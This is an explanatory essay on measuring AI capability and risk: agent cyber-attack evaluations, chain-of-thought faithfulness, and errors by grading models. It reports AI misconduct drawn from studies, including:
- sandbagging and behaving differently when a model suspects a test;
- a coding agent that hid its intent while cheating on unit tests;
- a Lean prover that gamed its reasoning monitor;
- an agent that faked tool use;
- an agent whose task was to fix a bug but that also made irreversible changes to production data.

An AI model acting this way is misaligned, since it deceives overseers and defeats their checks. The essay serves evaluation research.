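Cyber evaluations already record milestones, though mostly to measure partial progress. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built two simulated networks for agents to attack, one requiring 32 steps and the other seven. On the longer attack, with a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, released in August 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed an average of 9.8. The best single run completed 22 steps. In later AISI tests, a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in six of ten attempts.

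Average progress showed improvement well before any model finished the attack. But it doesn't measure the probability of success. A model that always completes 16 steps averages 16, and so does a model that completes all 32 half the time and none otherwise. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the 32 steps into nine milestones and scores progress in five runs of up to 100 million tokens. An evaluator could use the same milestones as levels for splitting by saving the simulated network each time an agent reached one.

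Token limits cause another underestimate. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the number of tokens an agent needed rose roughly in proportion to how long the task would take a skilled person. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and the evaluator records those runs as failures. About 8% of AISI's shorter cyber tasks were solvable only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and no model finished the 32-step attack with fewer than 30 million. When the budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of task that the best models could complete 80% of the time rose from about two hours to 14.

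More runs with the same limit would not correct this. If the evaluator has saved the final states, they can correct it the same way as for early stopping, by continuing a random sample of the capped runs with a larger budget. The result estimates performance at the larger budget only if the agent didn't know about the original limit, since it might otherwise have rushed or given up early.

### Why underestimates are more dangerous

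An evaluator who overestimates a risk may delay a release or require unnecessary safeguards, but further tests can reveal the mistake. An evaluator who underestimates it may approve a system without enough safeguards and then have less reason to keep testing. In the two-route example, suppose a developer must add safeguards if an agent's success rate on a dangerous task exceeds 4%. The true rate is 5%, but with 1,000 samples per milestone, the milestone method would almost never produce an estimate above 4%.

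The best method for estimating a rare event's probability can depend on how much worse it is to underestimate than to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared ways of estimating how often small language models choose a given next token across random inputs, for probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The test came from Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). Importance sampling over inputs often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu's own method, which applies splitting to the models' internal activations, was the most accurate or nearly so when underestimates and overestimates were penalized about equally. When underestimates were penalized much more, an older method did better because it tended to overestimate. Overestimates can also be harmful,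 since false alarms can draw attention away from real problems.

A cautious evaluator can report an upper limit instead of a best estimate, but the limit has to allow for routes that nobody listed. If 1,000 full runs contain no successes by an unlisted route, the rate of such successes could still be as high as 0.3%. Measuring the milestones more precisely can't bring the upper limit on the total below 0.3% unless the evaluator can also rule out unlisted routes. This may be possible for a task like setting up a Bitcoin wallet, where the agent must download the software, create the wallet and generate an address in that order, but it is much harder for an open-ended cyberattack. Either way, the limit applies only to behaviour during the test, which may differ from behaviour in use.

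## Which assumptions free-form reasoning breaks

Experiments often find that a model's written reasoning is unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't reflect what produced the answer. Unfaithful traces can still reduce noise. An exact conditional expectation and an estimate corrected with graded runs both have the right mean even when the trace is misleading, because they use it only as a correlate of the outcome. Free-form reasoning causes problems when it breaks other assumptions, which it does more easily than logged actions do.

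### Unfaithful traces can still predict outcomes

Take the agent that picks a good plan 40% of the time and a bad plan 60% of the time, with success rates of 90% and 10%. Suppose the evaluator sees only the agent's statement of its plan, and the agent always names the plan it did not pick. An evaluator who believed the statements would estimate a success rate of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58 instead of 0.42. But among graded runs, those naming the bad plan would succeed 90% of the time. A predictor fitted to the graded runs would therefore work as well as one based on honest statements.

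Now suppose the agent names the wrong plan at random in a quarter of its runs. Runs that name the good plan then succeed 63% of the time and the others 25% of the time, and the overall success rate is still 42%. The statement explains 15% of the variance in outcomes, compared with 63% if it were always true (or always false), and a corrected estimate can remove at most that share. The false statements make the estimate less precise but don't bias it.

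METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) tested whether a model's chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning it writes before its answer, can reveal that it used a clue. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gave models maths problems that they had failed ten times out of ten, together with a clue to the answer, so a correct answer meant that the model had used the clue. When the clue was simple, the models often didn't mention it. A second model then read the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue, and judged whether the first model had used one. It caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue, and about 99% even for the simplest clues. It wrongly flagged 3.8% of the runs without a clue.

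These figures may overstate the detector's accuracy. The runs without clues used problems that the models had solved at least once in ten tries, so differences in problem difficulty may have helped the detector tell the two groups apart. When the clue was too complex to use without written reasoning, the models almost always showed their steps or mentioned the clue. METR found only three possible exceptions in 21,272 runs.

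### Reasoning text can leave out what decided the answer

A test environment logs every command an agent runs, whether or not the agent mentions it. Nothing similar verifies the agent's reasoning, which can be false even about the agent's own actions. *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems* (Gritta, Paul and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built on OpenAI's o3-mini that had to add up the points scored by a group of racing drivers. The agent wrote as if it had used the code interpreter, but it had only simulated using it.

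Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, measured how much an answer depends on the written steps. They asked 16 models to think step by step and split each response into sentences. They then removed one sentence at a time, showed the model the question with the remaining sentences, and asked for the answer. In a second test, they showed it the question with only one of the sentences.

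| Model and task | Deleting one sentence changed the answer | One sentence alone gave the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6-R, medical questions | 1.7% | 88.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, medical questions | 4.0% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.4, sentiment of film reviews | 0.1% | 98.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B, school maths | 92.5% | 6.7% |
| o4-mini, sentiment of film reviews | 88.3% | 1.6% |

The first row covers 486 questions. Claude answered 93.4% of them correctly and wrote about six sentences for each. Basu and Chakraborty call this kind of reasoning decorative. But Claude could see the question in both tests, so the 88.9% may mostly reflect its ability to answer these questions without any reasoning.

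The sentences may also repeat each other's content. Basu and Chakraborty consider this objection and argue that if a model had k separate routes, each sufficient to reach its answer, deleting a step would change the answer at most 1/k of the time. They conclude that GPT-5.4 would need at least 1,000 routes. However, their inequality implies at most 1,000, and with only two such routes, deleting any one step would leave the answer unchanged.

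The high figures are doubtful for a different reason. A film review is either positive or negative, so even random guessing should reproduce the original answer about half the time, but o4-mini did so only 1.6% of the time. Many of its replies probably contained no answer that the scoring program could read. An earlier fault in that program had made Claude seem to depend on 73% of its steps in another task, and fixing it lowered the figure to 3.5%. Unreadable answers make reasoning look more important than it is, so they can't explain the low figure for Claude on medical questions.

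Two other studies of medical questions found similar results. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) also removes steps one at a time, on 100 questions. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reports that only about 10% of those steps affected the answer, and that removing a step improved answers about as often as it harmed them. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026) found that corrupting the reasoning left accuracy about the same across 14 models and four benchmarks. When the researchers made clinically meaningful changes to the question, 72.9% of the time neither the reasoning nor the answer reflected the change. Two clinicians found the original answer still defensible after 98.5% of the destructive edits behind this figure, so keeping the answer was usually reasonable, but the reasoning should have mentioned the new facts.

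Some researchers think "unfaithful" is too strong a word for much of this. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) attributes part of the apparent unfaithfulness to incompleteness, because a short text can't list every factor that influenced an answer. Whatever the reason for the omission, a missing factor weakens the correlation between the trace and the outcome, which makes a corrected estimate less precise. If the answer stays the same however the reasoning goes, it probably also stays the same from run to run, so the item has little within-item noise to reduce.

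Omissions do add bias when the evaluator uses the trace to decide the outcome. Suppose an evaluator estimates how often a model intends to deceive by counting the runs where the reasoning states that intention. Every unstated intention lowers the count, and the evaluator has no independent grade to correct it.

Developers can also withhold reasoning that the model did write. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four levels of access: the model's internal activations, the raw reasoning, a processed version such as a summary, and the explanation shown to users. The paper warns that a summary may drop hedging, backtracking and self-correction, and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was, though it does not test this. Hesitation is a plausible sign that a run is about to fail, so removing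 it could make the reasoning less predictive of the outcome. If the raw reasoning had a correlation of 0.6 with the outcome and the summary only 0.3, the largest possible reduction in variance would fall from 36% to 9%.

Continuing a run from a summary pasted into a prompt can add bias. The model is not in the state that the original run had reached, so its success rate may be higher or lower.

### The same words can mean different things in different models

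Suppose that among older models, runs containing the phrase "I verified this" succeeded 90% of the time and runs without it succeeded 30% of the time. A new model writes the phrase in every run but succeeds only 60% of the time. A plug-in estimate based on the older models would put its success rate at 90%. Every run gets the same prediction, so the standard error calculated from the predictions is zero, and more runs would not correct the estimate.

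If the evaluator grades n runs of the new model, the average prediction error will be about −0.3, which corrects the estimate to 0.6. The corrected estimate is unbiased, but its variance is 0.24/n, the same as for counting successes among the graded runs, because a phrase that appears in every run can't distinguish successful runs from failed ones.

In a milder case, the new model writes the phrase in 80% of its runs, and succeeds 65% of the time with it and 40% without it. Its success rate is again 60%, and the plug-in estimate is 78%. With unlimited ungraded traces, the basic corrected estimate has a variance of 0.250/n, slightly worse than counting, because the predictions differ by 60 points between the two kinds of run while the actual success rates differ by 25. Scaling the predictions by the best coefficient, 0.42, lowers the variance to 0.230/n, only 4% below counting.

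Training can change such features quickly. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a training penalty meant to keep words typical of self-reflection out of the language model's ordinary answers. Near the end of training, the average response to a maths problem contained 7.3 of these words without the penalty and 0.6 with it. Responses were also shorter with the penalty, but the rate per 1,000 characters still fell from 0.75 to 0.21. A predictor that treated these words as a sign of careful checking would score the two versions of the model very differently, even if they solved the same problems.

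Models also differ in how closely their reasoning is tied to their answers. Basu and Chakraborty report that *Lie to Me* (2026) found faithfulness between 39.7% and 89.9% across 12 open-weight models, and that a model's training predicted its faithfulness better than its size did. The number of reasoning steps varies too. On medical questions, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote 17 sentences on average and Claude Opus wrote six. Deleting a sentence rarely changed either model's answer.

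Estimates of latent ability are more vulnerable to bias than success rates, because they rely on a relationship between traces and ability learned from other models. If older models that wrote "I verified this" were more able, the regressions will overestimate the ability of any new model that uses the phrase without being as able. As with reasoning length, this error is a bias specific to that model, and a large sample of other models doesn't reduce it.

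### Traits other than ability

The psychometric method of Zhang and colleagues assumes local independence, which means that once ability is accounted for, behaviour on other items does not help predict success on a given item. But AI models have other persistent traits that affect both their traces and their outcomes. A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, or deliberately do badly on questions about dangerous skills. It may also habitually refuse or alter requests that seem risky.

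Suppose 100 models have the same ability and would each solve an item 80% of the time if they tried their best. Twenty of them deliberately underperform and solve it 20% of the time. On other items, these 20 often write that they might be in a test, and so do 20 of the models that try their best. The 40 models that write this solve the item 50% of the time on average, and the other 60 solve it 80% of the time. For an item with average discrimination and difficulty (a = 1 and b = 0), the first regression gives the 40 a prediction of 0 and the other 60 a prediction of 0.25, although all 100 have the same ability. The 20 models that mention tests but try their best get the same lower prediction as the 20 that underperform. Outcomes alone already gave the underperforming models scores below their true ability, and the traces now seem to confirm those scores.

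Models do consider whether they are being tested. *Section 4a*, hugobowne's summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model did so in about 29% of the transcripts in a behavioural audit, including cases where it did so only privately. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 also reports significant rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about being graded, which the models do not always put into words. A search for phrases about tests would therefore miss some cases.

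This awareness can change what a model does. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes results from tests in which Anthropic suppressed that model's internal representations associated with recognising a test. Some kinds of misaligned behaviour became modestly more common, especially cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, while most other results barely changed. The model may therefore be more willing to help with misuse in deployment than in tests. Alternatively, checking whether it is being tested may be part of how the model spots misuse, in which case it would also do so in deployment. The suppression reduced what the model wrote about being tested more than it reduced its unstated awareness, so the amount of such text is a poor measure of that awareness.

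Safety habits are another example. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) studies cases in which a model should stay faithful to a source but silently overrides the task. When GPT-4o fails, it most often discusses the document's structure in its reasoning and never mentions the override. Claude more often replaces the task with a safety evaluation in its reasoning, which looks responsible to a reader who hasn't seen the original instruction. The outputs are equally unfaithful to the source, but the traces have little in common, so a feature that reveals the habit in one model may not reveal it in another.

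A tendency to seek reward could link behaviour across items as well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of one training run. Each version was taught that its grader would reward one behaviour and that its users or developers would prefer another. Later versions more often chose the behaviour the grader would reward. Such a model might do well on any item whose scoring rule it can guess, and its traces would show it guessing.

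None of these traits biases a corrected success rate for the test itself, because the graded runs come from the same model under the same conditions. But if the model behaves differently outside the test, every estimate from test runs, even a plain count of successes, measures the wrong success rate, and reducing the noise only makes the evaluator more confident in it.

### Training that rewards the look of reasoning

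A predictor fitted to past traces works only if the relationship between traces and outcomes stays the same. People who learn that a test scores their method can change how they work. An AI model's method can change even if it has no information about the scoring, because training reinforces whatever got a high score.

In March 2025, OpenAI studied a coding agent whose task was to make all the unit tests in a repository pass. A monitor that read the agent's reasoning and actions was very successful at flagging attempts to subvert the tests. But Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *The Most Forbidden Technique* that when training also penalised the reasoning that gave the agent away, the agent learned, under enough pressure, to hide its intent while it continued to cheat.

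*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) describes a small model trained to translate mathematical statements into the proof language Lean. The reward depended partly on whether the result compiled and partly on a monitor that read only the reasoning. The model learned to write reasoning that named the right inequality and the relevant lemma, but its output was three theorems that each asserted only "True", with a placeholder instead of a proof. The output compiled, and the monitor did not flag a problem. A predictor fitted before this training would have predicted success from the careful wording.

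Developers have since accidentally exposed reasoning to graders. OpenAI reported in May 2026 that graders had seen the reasoning in some training runs for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear loss of monitorability, which is how well a monitor can detect behaviour from the reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* (2026) reports that 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training runs were affected. Graders could see the reasoning in 8% of training episodes for Anthropic's Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

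Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis and judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the concern. The remaining concern is about rare content. Suppose a model mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected runs, and the grader penalised it only in those cases. The penalty would then apply in about 1.5 of every 100,000 training runs. (Redwood's review gives a figure ten times as high.) The model could learn to stop mentioning such goals without any change in average measures of monitorability. In another post, *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Redwood Research adds that later models could partly inherit the altered reasoning if developers begin training them on these models' traces.

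Training can change a model's reasoning even when the rewards don't depend on it. Yunseok Han and colleagues (2026), cited by Basu and Chakraborty, found that reinforcement learning with rewards only for correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while accuracy held steady. Other kinds of training pressure may do less harm. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) tests models after training for shorter reasoning, which, as the title indicates, was not always worse. It measures faithfulness by whether a model's answer and reasoning on one question help an observer predict its answer to a similar question. This measure is close to what noise reduction needs, because it depends on whether the trace is informative about behaviour rather than whether it is a true account.

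A change in the traces biases a plug-in estimate, usually upward, because training favours features that look like success. The correction still removes this bias, but it reduces noise less as bad runs come to look like good ones. Estimates of latent ability have no such correction, so the model would rank too high.

### Errors by models that grade traces

Traces are long, so evaluators usually have another model read them, and that model's mistakes add to those in the trace. Li and colleagues tested this approach on reasoning about security flaws in code. A jury of three OpenAI models saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer, and each model voted on whether the analysis was correct, partially correct or incorrect. For one of the three systems that produced the reasoning, the jury's verdicts matched the human labels 42% of the time, whereas always choosing "correct"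 would have matched 53% of the time. Across all three systems, the jury labelled only four of the 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

In one case, the jury accepted an analysis claiming that null characters inside a string would cause a buffer overflow. The functions all stop at the first null character, so the overflow can't happen that way. The jury had the reference answer, so missing information doesn't explain such errors. A human expert with the same material agreed moderately well with the original human labels (a kappa of 0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), while the jury's kappa with either person was about 0.15. Stricter instructions made the jury reject nearly everything instead.

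The jury might still be slightly useful as a control variate. Its kappa with the human labels ranged from 0.16 to 0.29 across the three systems. If we treat these values as rough correlations, the jury could remove between 3% and 8% of the variance.

Judges also differ systematically. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) had 16 models rate the severity of failures in 2,904 coding traces from 1 to 10. In one trace, an agent asked to fix a bug and write tests also ran a full production pipeline, which made hard-to-reverse changes to real data. The reference rating was 8, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated it 2, Claude Opus 4.8 rated it 5 and GPT-5.5 rated it 7. If an evaluator counted every rating of 7 or more as a serious failure, the measured failure rate would depend on the choice of judge.

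Asking the same judge again averages out its noise but not its bias. Averaging different judges worked better in Apollo Research's tests, especially when the judges came from different developers. The errors of some Claude models had a correlation of 0.78. Averaging two such judges would reduce the variance of their errors by only 11%, compared with 50% if the errors were independent. The reference ratings also came from models, so the study measures agreement with the process that produced them better than it measures accuracy. However, the researchers had refined that process until it matched their own view in 99 of 100 cases.

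An agent's own report can be an even weaker basis for a score. Suppose an evaluator asks an agent to invent a better training method, and the agent achieves only a small part of the hoped-for gain but calls the result a success. An evaluator who predicted the outcome from the report would rate the agent too highly.

A very accurate reader can still give a badly biased rate when the behaviour is rare. Suppose METR's detector, with its 99.3% detection rate and 3.8% false alarm rate, reads the runs of a model that uses a hidden clue 1% of the time. It would flag 4.8% of the runs, nearly five times the true rate. Used as a control variate, the detector could remove about 20% of the variance. If the model used clues half the time, it could remove 91%.

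### What evaluators can do

The most direct remedy is to rely on logged actions and checkable steps. Gritta and colleagues wrote checklists of yes-or-no questions for 20 research tasks, such as whether the agent used a search tool to find a race calendar and whether it named the right race. Model judges agreed with people 94% to 99% of the time, a far better result than the security jury's. This is probably because it is much easier to judge whether a tool call took place than whether an argument is sound.

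Checklists expose invented tool use, but they don't show why an agent took a step, and an agent can follow the recommended steps and still fail. On the racing question, GPT-4.1-mini scored 97 out of 100 for following the process but got the answer wrong, while GPT-4.1 scored 84 and got it right. Training can distort actions as well as words. An agent rewarded for running tests could learn to run them and ignore the results, though this would take more compute than writing "I verified this", and the log would contain the test results.

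Refitting the predictor for each model deals with phrases whose meaning changes. The evaluator needs graded runs of the new model, which the correction requires anyway, and should use separate runs for fitting and correcting. But if the new model writes the same phrase in every run, the refitted predictor will give every run 60%, which is unbiased but doesn't reduce noise. The evaluator also has to refit after each update to the model or to the program that summarises its reasoning. Refitting is harder for latent ability, because the regressions need many models and there is only one new model.

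Developers can keep traces out of training rewards. OpenAI has a policy of not grading reasoning directly, and it found its accidental violations with an automated system that scans training runs. This removes the most direct pressure on the reasoning, but rewarding outputs can still affect it, as can training new models on the outputs of old ones. Redwood Research considers it very plausible that these indirect effects matter more than the small amount of accidental grading. An outside evaluator usually can't check any of this. OpenAI says its models' reasoning is generally interpretable and easy to monitor today, but that this may not last.

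Finally, the evaluator can audit predictions against graded outcomes from a random sample of runs. For an ordinary success rate, this protects against bias from omissions, changed wording, training pressure and careless readers, as long as the grades don't come from the same kind of reader. The audit should also compare the trace-based predictor with a simpler one. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues used a monitor to detect when a hint from a supposed authority had changed a model's answer. The monitor was right on a small set of cases, but a rule that used only the final answer did equally well, so the experiment gave no evidence that the reasoning helped.

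An audit is much weaker for rare harms. If a reader finds nothing harmful in 10,000 traces, and people then check 300 of them at random and also find nothing, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. An audit also can't show how the model would behave if it didn't suspect a test, because the graded runs come from the same test. To investigate that, the evaluator has to change the conditions, for example by making the items resemble ordinary use. An evaluator with access to the model's internals could instead suppress the model's awareness of being tested, as Anthropic did.
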